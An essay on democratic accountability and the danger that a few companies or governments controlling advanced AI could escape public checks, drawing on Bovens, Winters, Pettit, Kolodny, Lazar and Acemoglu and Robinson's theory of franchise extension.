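# Democratic accountability and the risk of oligarchic control over AI

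## What democratic accountability and oligarchy mean, and how the argument runs

Democratic accountability means that people who hold power must explain their conduct to the public or its representatives, who can judge it and impose sanctions. Oligarchy is rule, or decisive political influence, by a small group whose position rests on wealth or on control of a key resource. Economists, AI researchers, campaigners and politicians have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become such a resource. They worry far more about the people who control AI than about AI escaping control. A small number of company leaders and officials may come to depend less on everyone else, and so have less reason to answer to them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) asks "who controls those who control the AI" and links the question to the old Latin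 puzzle of who guards the guardians.

### Accountability

In everyday politics, "accountability" often means little more than good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the word a narrower meaning that can be used to check whether accountability exists. He defined it as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must tell the forum what it did and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

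Scholars have disputed whether the third part, consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He counts fines and prosecutions as consequences, but also a minister's resignation under an unwritten rule and the public embarrassment of explaining a failure on television. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. An auditor, for example, usually exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it.

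This definition excludes some practices that are often mistaken for accountability. Transparency is necessary but not sufficient, because published information may never reach anyone with the standing to question it. An AI company that publishes its safety test results is not yet accountable to the public in Bovens's sense if nobody can demand the results it left out and it faces no consequences for a bad answer. Consultation also falls short, because it gathers opinions before a decision and involves no judgement afterwards.

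Accountability is democratic only if the forum is the public or someone acting for it. In a parliamentary system, Bovens explains, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and the duty to explain runs back up the same chain. A private company is outside that chain because voters never delegated anything to it. Its managers may answer strictly to shareholders, but they answer to the public only where law or politics creates a forum that can make them.

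### Formal and informal checks

A formal check is a limit on power that comes from law. Elections are the most familiar kind, but they limit power only partly. O'Donnell (1998), in *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, distinguished "vertical" accountability, which governments owe to voters, from "horizontal" accountability, in which courts, legislatures and oversight agencies restrain other parts of the state. Many of the newer democracies he surveyed had reasonably fair elections but weak horizontal checks. In Peru, for example, the elected president, Alberto Fujimori, overrode the legislature and the judges. Elections also come years apart, and between them restraint depends on agencies that have legal powers, enough independence to use them and the will to do so.

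These checks can change at different times. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) measures them for 177 states and territories from 1900 to 2016, and adds a "diagonal" kind for the media and civil society. In South Africa, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984, as the apartheid government attempted reforms from above. Diagonal accountability followed in 1990, when the government released political prisoners, and vertical accountability reached higher levels only after the 1994 elections. So a country can lose one kind of check and keep another, at least for a time.

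An informal check is a limit that comes from needing other people's cooperation. A ruler needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies and workers who produce something to tax. If enough of them refuse, the ruler's plan fails, whether or not it is legal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, describes this need for cooperation as a "natural check" on people who seize or entrench power illegitimately. It adds that advanced AI could remove the check by doing the work of the people who might have refused.

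Informal checks are not accountability as Bovens defines it, because they don't require anyone to explain their conduct and have the explanation judged. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd make the order fail without asking their general to justify it. The great advantage of this kind of control is that it can work even when no court is willing to act. A drawback, which supporters of the argument mention less often, is that officials who can obstruct a coup can also obstruct a lawful reform that voters chose.

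The press fits neither category neatly. Journalists rely on legal freedoms, but they have no legal power to punish anyone, and a government can carry on without their help. They matter because they inform voters, courts and people who might refuse to cooperate.

### Oligarchy

Aristotle gave the classic definition of oligarchy in the fourth century BC. He thought a government is an oligarchy when people rule because of their wealth and in the interest of the wealthy. He considered the number of rulers almost incidental, since oligarchs are few because the rich happen to be few everywhere.

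The political scientist Jeffrey Winters has revived this view in his book *Oligarchy* (2011). As quoted in a review in La Vie des idées, he defines oligarchs as people who command "massive concentrations of material resources" that they can use to defend their wealth or social position. Oligarchy is the politics of that defence. In FORO's interview *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters contrasts oligarchs with elites such as Gandhi or Martin Luther King, whose power came from the admiration of millions of people. Followers can withdraw their admiration, but an oligarch's fortune doesn't come from voters, and they can't take it away without a fight over taxes or property.

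On this account, oligarchs can prevail in a democracy without holding office. Winters counts the United States as a "civil oligarchy", in which the state protects everyone's property by law and the very rich pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to protect their income from taxation. In his later book, *The Blind Spot*, he goes further, writing that the rich dominate "not despite democracy but through it" (quoted in Prospect).

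The reviewer for La Vie des idées objects that people normally use "oligarchy", like "monarchy", for the main feature of a political system. A country where the rich get their way on taxes but often lose on other matters has "oligarchic elements". The reviewer also asks what, apart from a society with no differences of wealth, would *not* count as an oligarchy under Winters's definition. The complaint is fair, and it matters for AI because if every rich democracy is already an oligarchy, we learn very little from a warning that AI might produce one. The warning is informative only if it concerns a change of degree, from influence over some policies to decisive influence over most of them.

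The definition above is slightly wider than Winters's. It adds "or on control of a key resource" because a general or president who commanded a state's most capable AI systems might own very little, yet hold the same kind of power as the owner of a company that built them.

### The argument in five premises

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work about as well as people, or better.

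1. Control of advanced AI gives great power over economies, governments and armies.
2. A few companies and governments hold that control.
3. AI weakens informal checks, because powerful people can use it in place of people who might refuse to cooperate.
4. Formal checks must therefore carry more of the load.
5. The same concentration of power can erode the formal checks.

The argument contains two claims. The first, made in premises 1 and 2, is that there is more power to check. The second, made in premises 3 and 4, is that fewer other checks remain. People often conflate the two, but either could be true without the other.

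AI could weaken the mutual dependence between elites and workers even if no AI company became dominant. Carvalho notes in a footnote that, of the three ways he describes in which AI could amplify political and economic change, only the growth of corporate power depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leading firms. If one company supplied the AI on which most banks and hospitals depend, it would have great power, but if it still needed thousands of engineers, they could walk out in protest. If dozens of firms instead sold cheap and equally good AI, no supplier would have much power, but a government could buy enough of it to run its tax offices and police with a tenth of the staff. That government would have lost most of the people who could have said no. Breaking up the largest AI companies would therefore address the growth of corporate power but not the weakening of mutual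 dependence.

Premise 2 is disputable. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues for concern but also lists reasons why power might stay spread out. Training methods could change so that more firms reach the frontier, or commercial competition could keep strong models available to ordinary people. Premise 3 is a forecast about institutions that still employ many people. It does not strictly require AGI, since replacing the officials whose refusal matters is a smaller task than replacing everyone. Carvalho's worst case does assume AGI, but he thinks that wide use of existing or imminent systems could trigger some of the same forces.

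Premise 4 follows from premise 3 only if the public wants at least as much protection as it had before and the informal checks were preventing some abuses of power. Automating the army removes less protection in a country whose soldiers already fire on protesters when ordered to.

Under premise 5, a legislature may not be able to strengthen formal checks just by paying for more inspectors, because a very powerful company or ruler would try to influence both legislators and inspectors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles, describes a less visible way for these checks to fail. Democratic institutions and oversight boards might stay in place but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy. The paper compares such governments to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil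 and can neglect their citizens because they do not need their taxes.

### An illustration with three checks

The following numbers are invented. They show only how the load shifts from one kind of check to another.

Suppose that powerful people attempt 1,000 abuses. Officials and soldiers, acting as two informal checks, each stop 60% of the abuses that reach them, and a court, acting as a formal check, stops 80%. The officials stop 600 and leave 400. The soldiers stop 240 of those and leave 160. The court stops 128, so 32 get through, or 3.2% of the attempts. If the checks stop shares *a*, *b* and *f*, the share that gets through is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*), which here is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.032.

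| Case | Each informal check stops | Formal check stops | Abuses that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 80% | 3.2% |
| Informal checks half as strong | 30% | 80% | 9.8% |
| Informal checks gone | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Informal checks gone, formal check also weaker | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Informal checks gone, old protection restored | 0% | 96.8% | 3.2% |

Without the informal checks, a court that works as well as before lets through more than six times as many abuses. To let through no more than it did before, it would have to stop 96.8% of them, cutting its failure rate from one in five to about one in thirty. The fourth row adds premise 5.

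The same arithmetic can separate the effect of higher stakes from the effect of substitution. If all three checks stay in place but each successful abuse does ten times the damage, the court must stop 98% of the abuses that reach it to hold total damage steady. That happens to be slightly more than it had to stop when both informal checks were lost. If the informal checks are lost and the damage is also ten times greater, the court must stop 99.68%.

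The calculation assumes that the checks work independently, so that an abuse the officials miss is no more likely than any other to get past the court. Real checks overlap, and to the extent that they do, the example exaggerates the danger. If the court would have caught everything that the officials and soldiers caught, 20% of abuses would have got through from the start, and losing the informal checks would make no difference. A well-hidden abuse may also escape all the checks.

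Dependence between checks has the opposite effect. O'Donnell observed that oversight agencies are rarely effective alone; they work in networks, and in major cases they usually need a court or legislature to act on their findings. Courts need witnesses and documents, which often come from the officials AI might replace. If the court's success rate fell to 50% once no insider could testify, half of all abuses would get through. The number of attempts would probably change too. Bovens points out that actors anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust their conduct beforehand, so weaker checks may lead to abuses that nobody would have tried before. But Lührmann and colleagues note that overseers sometimes disagree and weaken one another, in which case losing one could help.

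Nobody has measured these effects for AI. The most serious omission seems to be that formal checks depend on informal ones, so losing the informal checks can damage the formal ones even when nobody sets out to attack them. If so, the example is more likely to understate the problem than to overstate it.

### Who has made the argument

Among economists, Carvalho has given one of the fullest versions of the argument, though he calls his scenario a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome that would be catastrophic. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems and argues that today's checks and balances suit "a world which runs on human labour". Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, warns about gradual economic change and the erosion of public understanding as well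 as deliberate seizures of power.

Critics of corporate power reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute argues that AI already concentrates power in a few technology companies, whether or not the technology works well. Its low opinion of what AI can do quickly became outdated, but its argument about power does not depend on that opinion. It treats talk of AGI as a story that serves the companies' interests, so it disagrees with Carvalho and 80,000 Hours about why to worry, though less about whom to watch.

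Elected politicians have raised this concern too. In his farewell address as US president in January 2025, Joe Biden warned of an oligarchy taking shape in America and of a "tech-industrial complex", and called for safeguards on AI.

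## Why unaccountable power is objectionable even when it is used well

Some of the oldest objections to unaccountable power apply even when it is used well, though people who warn of oligarchy usually expect the oligarchs to behave badly. Suppose that 50 million people use one company's AI system to do their jobs, run small businesses and get medical and legal advice. The company can change how the system behaves, or withdraw it, at any time. So far it has used this power only to improve the system, and its users are content.

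Philosophers have raised two kinds of objection to arrangements like this. Relational objections concern the relationships between people, so they apply even if the company is kind. Instrumental objections concern the likely effects of unaccountable power, so they weaken if there is good reason to expect good results.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, explains in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, that the Romans considered a slave unfree even if his master was so gentle and gullible that the slave did more or less as he pleased. The slave still acted only by his master's permission. American colonists made a similar complaint in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a hated tax, but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished, so the colonists remained under its power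 even when it treated them kindly.

Pettit calls this condition domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices when one has no control over that power. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts as interference removing an option, replacing it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. The AI company could do all of these. For example, it could withdraw the system, attach new conditions to its use, or train it to give slanted advice.

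Pettit limits serious complaints about domination to "basic liberties", the choices people need in order to live well in their society, such as speaking, moving home and making contracts. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. On this view, people who need a company's system to earn a living might have a serious complaint about its power over them, but people who play a video game it could withdraw would not. Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that basic liberties already increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account, and concludes that all citizens of digital societies are dominated.

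Critics of Pettit's theory have long worried that sweeping conclusions like this one have no clear limit. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, then any group of strangers who could gang up on someone dominates that person, and domination becomes too common to complain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination". Pettit replies that an agent who can interfere now is different from one who might come to exist. The company in the example is an actual agent and knows what it can do. Five rival AI companies that might one day agree to shut somebody out are only a possible agent, unless they already understand that when one bans a customer, the others will follow.

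A harder question is how much the company would lose by using its power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025), which applies Pettit's theory to social media and advertising algorithms, repeats his image of freedom as open doors with no doorkeeper who could close them with little or no loss. An AI company that withdrew a popular system would lose a great deal of revenue, so it doesn't quite fit the image of that doorkeeper. It would lose much less by quietly changing the system's answers. On this account, users have more to fear from small changes they can't detect than from the system's withdrawal.

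### Standing below another person

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that Pettit has misdescribed the slave's complaint. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that the wrong lies in standing below another person in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. He takes familiar convictions, such as that corruption and discrimination are wrong, and argues that we can't fully explain them without a basic claim against being anyone's inferior. Wilson (2024), in a review also titled *The Pecking Order*, sets out the central case of an ideal state that meets everyone's claims to a better life and uses force only in justified defence. Most people would still think this state needed some special justification, and Kolodny thinks this is because some people in it are above the rest. The AI company is in a similar position because it meets people's needs and forces nobody, yet a few people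 in it decide how 50 million others may work.

Kolodny accepts that many inequalities of power are harmless. "Tempering factors" can make them harmless, such as when the inequality is brief, narrow or easy to escape, or when the people involved meet as equals elsewhere. Where someone must hold an office, it helps if the holder has no more discretion than the job requires and if everyone subject to the office has an equal opportunity to influence it. The company's leaders have more discretion than their jobs require, and the people subject to their power don't have an equal opportunity to influence it.

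Kolodny's later reply to critics, *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), calls worries about domination an "unstable amalgam" of a concern for protection against invasion and an objection to hierarchy. He imagines a society where drivers often pick up white hitchhikers and never black ones. Refusing someone a lift doesn't seem to interfere with that person's choices, but white people end up with more power than black people. An AI company could do something similar by selling its best model to favoured customers and a weaker one to everyone else. Kolodny's theory condemns that directly, while Pettit's condemns it only if the favoured customers gain power over other people's basic liberties.

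The hitchhiking case also raises a doubt about the main example, since withdrawing an AI system may not be interference if it is like refusing a lift. The answer seems to depend on whether people rely on the system. A driver who abandons a passenger halfway across a desert removes an option that the passenger had and was counting on. A company that withdraws a system after people have built their livelihoods on it is more like that driver than like one who refuses a lift.

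### Pettit's reply

In his 2026 paper, Pettit accepts that domination and what Kolodny calls inferiority, which Pettit calls subordination, are different complaints that draw on the same examples. His main criticism is that goodwill can end subordination too easily. On Kolodny's account, greater power makes someone a superior only if that person exercises or welcomes it, or if the weaker party submits to it. Pettit's example is the marriage of Torvald and Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If Torvald were wholly well-meaning and regretted the power that the law gave him over his wife, she would no longer be subordinated, but she would still be dominated until the law changed. Pettit also argues that Kolodny's view implies that weaker people are partly to blame if they fail to be defiant.

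This reply is strong for a marriage but weaker for an AI company, because Torvald can leave his power unused and the company's leaders can't. Somebody has to decide what the system will refuse to do, how it answers disputed questions and when a new version replaces it, and each of these decisions is an exercise of power over the users. So users remain subordinate even to well-meaning leaders unless tempering factors are present. But Pettit's further point does apply to the company. He observes that people could treat Kolodny's conditions either as limits imposed on officials or as ideals that officials adopt for themselves, and he suspects that Kolodny means ideals. A company that promised restraint in a charter it could rewrite would have adopted an ideal without accepting a limit.

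The two philosophers also disagree about whether a company can be a superior. Pettit thinks any organised body can dominate. Kolodny thinks only human beings can stand above or below one another, so a complaint about a company's power must be against its executives. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because Kolodny says the same of the state, which he regards as "other people" in robes and badges.

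Kolodny thinks that Pettit can't explain why a public that controlled the company wouldn't itself dominate everyone. Pettit answers that the public is more like a team with a few set procedures, such as voting, suing and protesting, than an agent that can form any plan it likes. Similarly, the rules of the road help drivers avoid collisions together but give them no way to attack cyclists together. His test of good public control is whether people who lose a decision have reason to regard it as "tough luck" rather than a sign of ill will. Someone whose AI system disappeared after a fair public procedure could regard the loss as tough luck, while someone cut off by an executive would have to guess at the motive.

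Elections alone wouldn't satisfy either philosopher. Sharp (2023) remarks in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* that choosing one's next master together with a million fellow bondsmen does little to temper servitude. Users who elected the company's chief executive would likewise gain little if the winner could then do anything. Sharp's deeper objection to Kolodny is that claims to a better life rest on an interest in flourishing, but Kolodny names no interest on which claims against inferiority rest. Kolodny's theory therefore offers little to persuade a reader who sees nothing wrong with hierarchy apart from its effects.

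### What the power is for, how it is used and who holds it

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Pettit's idea of freedom, which he thinks conflates several values. He begins with protection from wrongful interference, equality between people and a community's ability to shape its own life. He defines governing as deciding on the norms of an institution or community, putting them into practice and enforcing them. AI companies govern when they decide what their systems will and won't help people do.

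Designers also govern differently from legislators. A person can break a law and take the punishment, but can't choose an option that designers have removed from a system. Lazar imagines a city called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes every forbidden act impossible. The city needs no police, and its residents have no duty to obey because they can't do otherwise. They could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose which acts to prevent.

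Lazar thinks such power must pass three tests, and a single decision can pass some of them and fail others. Suppose the company withdraws a model because it has been giving dangerous medical advice.

- *What is the power used for?* Protecting patients is a good purpose, so the decision passes.
- *How is it used?* The answer depends on whether the company gave notice and reasons, allowed appeals and followed rules that it couldn't waive.
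- *Who holds it?* The company passes only if the people subject to its decisions authorised it, through democratic procedures, to make them.

Lazar's example of passing two tests and failing the third is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but its authority comes from Facebook's decision to create it. He makes a related criticism of AI companies that train their systems to respect human values. At best, this training improves what the systems do, but it gives nobody outside the company a say in how the company chooses those values.

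A company might answer that its model is its own property. Lazar allows that people may do as they like within a domain that is properly theirs, and this is a good defence for a small company with many rivals. It becomes less plausible as the model starts to determine the terms on which people work and deal with one another. Lazar's demand for democratic authorisation is also difficult to meet in practice, because the users of one AI system may live in more than a hundred countries and have no parliament in common.

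### The arguments from bad results

Someone who cares only about results can still object to unaccountable power. Below are reasons 80,000 Hours gives to expect harm from extreme concentration of power, written as premises and conclusions.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | People in power serve others most reliably when neglect would cost them something. Rulers whose position is secure pay no such cost. | Even rulers who begin well may stop serving others when it becomes inconvenient. |
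| Errors | All rulers make mistakes, including moral ones that they can't see. Correction often depends on people who disagree and can force a change. | The mistakes of unchecked rulers last longer. |
| Selection | Seizing power usually means breaking rules. Unscrupulous people are readier to break them. | People who seize unchecked power are likely to be worse than average. |
| Permanent values | A small group holds a narrow range of values. AI systems could go on enforcing them after its members die. | One group's values, mistakes included, could become permanent. |

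80,000 Hours itself finds the argument from incentives "more brittle" than the intuition that a handful of people shouldn't control everyone's future. It raises the objection that rulers often repress people because they fear losing power, so a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to torture dissidents. The Khmer Rouge, its example of tyranny, murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people, but fear of hidden enemies drove many of the purges. Perfectly secure rulers might therefore neglect people more often than terrorise them, although security would not restrain a ruler moved by spite or fanaticism.

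Selection matters most if someone seizes power and much less if a company grows powerful by selling a good product. Reluctant, public-spirited people might also take control because they feared what others would do with it. Elections attract ambitious people too, but voters can vote them out.

The argument from errors is the most serious one against a well-meaning oligarchy, because it doesn't assume bad motives. A company can often fix an ordinary fault faster than a legislature could, since customers complain and engineers can restore the previous version within hours. Moral mistakes are harder to correct because the people making them don't recognise them. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy.

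Until now, the deaths of rulers have limited how long their mistakes last. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the ruler changes every 20 years and each change has a 30% chance of ending some injustice. The injustice then has about a 17% chance (0.7^5) of surviving five changes. If the ruler's AI systems keep the same policy in force indefinitely, there are no such chances to end it. A single worldwide regime would also have no foreign rival that might defeat it or show its people a better way to live.

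The argument from permanent values has two weak points. It assumes that AI systems would faithfully pass their rulers' goals on to each new generation of systems, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Part of the objection is also to permanence rather than oligarchy, since a democracy could use AI to make its own blind spots permanent. Concentrated power makes the danger worse mainly because fewer people are free to disagree and try something else. 80,000 Hours concedes that rulers who cared about moral questions might reflect on them more than a democracy would, though they would draw on a narrower range of experience.

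### Could consent, good rulers, wealth or law answer the objections?

Defenders of the company can reply that its users agreed to its terms and are free to leave. Agreement alone is a weak defence. Pettit told Mounk that the republican tradition rejects contracts that give one side dominating power over the other, and he criticises American employment contracts that let employers fire people at will. Freedom to leave is a much better defence. If a user can move to an equally good rival in an afternoon, the company has little power over her and strong reason to treat her well. Being able to leave easily therefore largely answers both the relational objections and the argument from incentives.

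Leaving an AI company's system becomes expensive once people have built a business around it, and the company could then use the threat of cutting off access as leverage. Leaving one supplier may also mean joining another just like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that nineteenth-century labour activists made this point about employers, arguing that a worker could refuse any particular boss but couldn't earn a living without one. Other people, such as loan applicants whose bank uses the system to assess them, never signed up with the AI company and so have no account with it to close.

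Another defence is that wise rulers might decide better than voters. The best-known recent version is the political philosopher Jason Brennan's case for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that nobody should have to submit to an ignorant electorate, just as nobody should have to submit to the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence. Among other schemes, he considers giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge. If such schemes worked, they would weaken the argument from errors.

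Arguments for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, would do little to justify unaccountable control by an AI company. An epistocracy could still have millions of voters, courts and a constitution. Building a successful AI company shows that its founders understand technology and business, but not that they can judge fairly between their own interests and everyone else's. The company's leaders might have better AI advice than voters do, but that is a reason to share the advice with voters.

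Brennan also attacks the relational case. He doubts that a vote protects anyone from domination, because one vote among millions changes almost nothing. Pettit can reply that the protection comes from what citizens control together. Kolodny replies that equality requires only that nobody has more say than anyone else, however small each person's share. But as Sharp notes, Kolodny leaves open whether a society without superiors and inferiors must be democratic at all. The relational objection is therefore less secure against a carefully limited epistocracy than against a company whose leaders answer to nobody. Lazar argues that even benevolent rule by proper procedures "remains authoritarian" if the people subject to it never authorised it.

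The case for benevolent rule is stronger in an emergency. A single AI developer would face less pressure to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to capabilities useful for making weapons. 80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously but argues that regulation and international agreements could manage the same risks, and that a struggle to become the single developer could make them worse. Lazar accepts that unaccountable power may be justified when it is the only way to meet a grave and urgent threat. This would not justify keeping the power once there was another way to meet the threat.

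A more direct reply to the argument from incentives is that AI could create so much wealth that even rulers with very little goodwill might provide for everyone. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, giving everyone twice today's average income would take only 2% of output. 80,000 Hours thinks most people might live better than the richest do now, but only if the powerful allowed it. Abundance would make the rulers' generosity cheaper and so perhaps more reliable, but everyone else would still depend on it, like the slave with the kindly master.

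The remaining reply is that companies already have to obey the law. With the right laws, this reply could fully answer the relational objections, because Pettit thinks such laws end domination between private parties. But Maas blames ineffective regulation for the domination she describes, and Hamilton argues that technology companies operate across too many borders and change too fast for national governments to hold them to account. Both claims are matters of degree, and whether the law is sufficient will differ between countries and between uses of AI. For example, a law against fraud limits what the company may tell its users but leaves it free to withdraw the system at any time.

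## How the need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers has supported democracy, and how automation could weaken it

Laws that restrain powerful people need explaining, because powerful people usually had to agree to them. In nineteenth-century Britain, the wealthy men who controlled Parliament gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. An influential theory is that they feared the people they had excluded. Other theories stress that rulers needed those people to fight, pay taxes or work. If any of these accounts is right, AI that did the work and the fighting could remove one of the reasons powerful people accept democracy.

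### Why elites extended the vote

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson developed the theory about fear. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they note that British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867, when the second of three major extensions of the vote passed, to about 19% by 1927. Members of Parliament could foresee something like this. One leading Conservative called the fight over reform a struggle between "property" and "mere numbers". The theory tries to explain why property owners gave in anyway.

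Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish between two kinds of power. Formal power comes from political institutions, and in a country run by an elite, only the elite has it. De facto power comes from what a group can do by force or disruption, and the excluded majority sometimes has a lot of it because of its numbers.

The majority can rarely use this power. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) explains that everyone gains from a successful revolt whether or not they took part, so each person would rather let others take the risks. Some movements have found ways round this. The Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement in Vietnam, gave land to peasants who helped it, even though private landholding went against its principles. More often, a lost war or a failed harvest brings people onto the streets only temporarily.

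While the danger lasts, the elite would like to buy the crowd off with lower rents or higher wages. The crowd's difficulty is that it needs these things next year too, when nobody will be threatening the elite. Rulers have often broken promises that they made under threat:

- In 1381 Richard II of England agreed to the demands of rebellious peasants. Once his officials had regained control, he kept none of his promises and said that the threats had made them invalid.
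- In 1781 perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 rebels came close to Bogotá, and the archbishop accepted their list of 35 demands. Royal troops arrived, the government hanged four rebels, and officials revoked the agreement.
- In 1905 Nicholas II of Russia promised civil liberties and an assembly with power over new laws. He dissolved the assembly the following year and its successor the year after that.

Giving people the vote makes the promise believable because it hands future decisions to the people who want the promise kept. When Prime Minister Earl Grey introduced the first British reform in 1831, he told Parliament that nobody opposed universal suffrage more than he did. His aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

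An elite can take the vote back, and many have. In the chapter *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is harder than breaking a promise, because political parties and trade unions grow up around elections and have a lot to lose if elections end, and because the majority may gain more control over the army.

### When a revolt would pay

The theory depends on revolt being worthwhile for the people who threaten it, and the book gives a simple condition for this. Suppose the rich receive a share θ of national income and everyone else receives 1 − θ. A revolt would destroy a share μ of income and leave the rich with nothing, so the rebels would divide the remaining 1 − μ. They gain if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which means that the rich receive a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy (θ > μ).

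The book assumes that every revolt succeeds. Suppose instead that a revolt succeeds with probability *q* and that failed rebels get nothing. The rebels then gain on average if *q*(1 − μ) is greater than 1 − θ. If the rich receive 60% of income, a revolt destroys 30%, and it has an 80% chance of success, the rebels can expect 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of national income. This is more than the 0.40 they have now, so their threat to revolt is credible.

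The same invented figures show why a temporary concession may fail where the vote works. Suppose the elite could raise everyone else's share from 40% to 60% without harming the economy, but does so only in years when revolt threatens.

| What the elite offers | Citizens' average share of income | Better than the 56% expected from revolt? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | No |
| Concessions, with a threat one year in ten | 42% | No |
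| Concessions, with a threat nine years in ten | 58% | Yes |
| The vote, and so 60% every year | 60% | Yes |

The third row implies that citizens who can threaten the elite almost all the time may never get the vote, because the elite will have to keep its promises anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why imperial Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

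They posted a correction to their paper under the same title, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2018). The version of the theory in Acemoglu's MIT lecture slides, *Lecture 8. Institutional Change and Democratization* (2019), is more complicated than the table. If citizens expect to get the vote soon, they may not revolt today, which tempts the elite to delay. In some cases the elite takes this risk, and sometimes a revolution follows.

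Now suppose that automation raises the rich's share of income to 80% and that surveillance and automated weapons cut the chance of a successful revolt to 10%. Rebels could expect 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 of national income, less than the 0.20 they already have. Although inequality has risen, the threat of revolt has gone, so the elite no longer needs to offer anything.

Rising inequality alone makes revolt more attractive, because people have less to lose. At the original level of inequality, revolt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 57%; when the rich take 80%, a chance above 29% is enough. The majority's position weakens only because *q* falls. The result also assumes that failed rebels lose everything. If they could go back to their old lives, revolt would be worthwhile whenever θ exceeded μ, however small the chance of success. Surveillance that identifies every rebel would therefore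 weaken the threat of revolt by making success less likely and punishment more certain.

An elite can also use repression to avoid granting the vote. In Acemoglu's lecture, the elite grants the vote only if repression would cost it more than a certain threshold. That threshold rises with inequality, because voters in a very unequal country would tax the rich more heavily. Automation could make repression cheaper and, by increasing inequality, make the elite willing to pay more for it. This part of the theory concerns countries that are not yet democracies, but Acemoglu and Robinson expect high inequality to make existing democracies less stable too.

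People may also find it harder to organise. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) uses game theory to argue that revolts need public signals. People in a city square can see the crowd and know that others see it too, whereas a million people on personalised feeds can share a grievance without knowing how many others share it. This is a mathematical result about an idealised protest, and real social media users have organised large protests. But it identifies a way for *q* to fall even if governments buy no drones.

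### Did fear of revolt really bring democracy?

Acemoglu and Robinson consider several rival explanations, including that elites came to believe excluding people from voting was unjust. They reply that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet full democracy reached Sweden and Germany only after the First World War. Women's suffrage in Britain is a large exception to their theory of how democracy came about. They accept that changing values explain it better, since the campaign never seriously threatened revolution.

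Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the British reform of 1867 to limit the damage from a change they regarded as inevitable, rather than to win new supporters. The reform increased the electorate by 145% in the towns but by only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and they lost the next election.

Historical cases like these can't show whether fear mattered generally, because historians can find unrest before almost any major reform. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) therefore looked for a source of fear outside each country. They tested whether European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after a revolution in a neighbouring country, and found robust evidence that they were. According to Democratic Audit's summary of the research, *The threat of revolution can play a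 pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries, which would raise a 10% chance of reform to about 16%. The link was stronger between countries that were close together or shared a language.

This is the best evidence for the theory, but a foreign revolution can spread democratic ideas as well as frighten an elite, and those ideas also travel most easily between neighbours who share a language. The method shows that events abroad encouraged reform, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of fear from that of persuasion.

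*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and survive, is more sceptical. It concludes that rulers' fear of being removed is unlikely to have been the driving force behind modern democracy. The main evidence is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had about 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but its rebels still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

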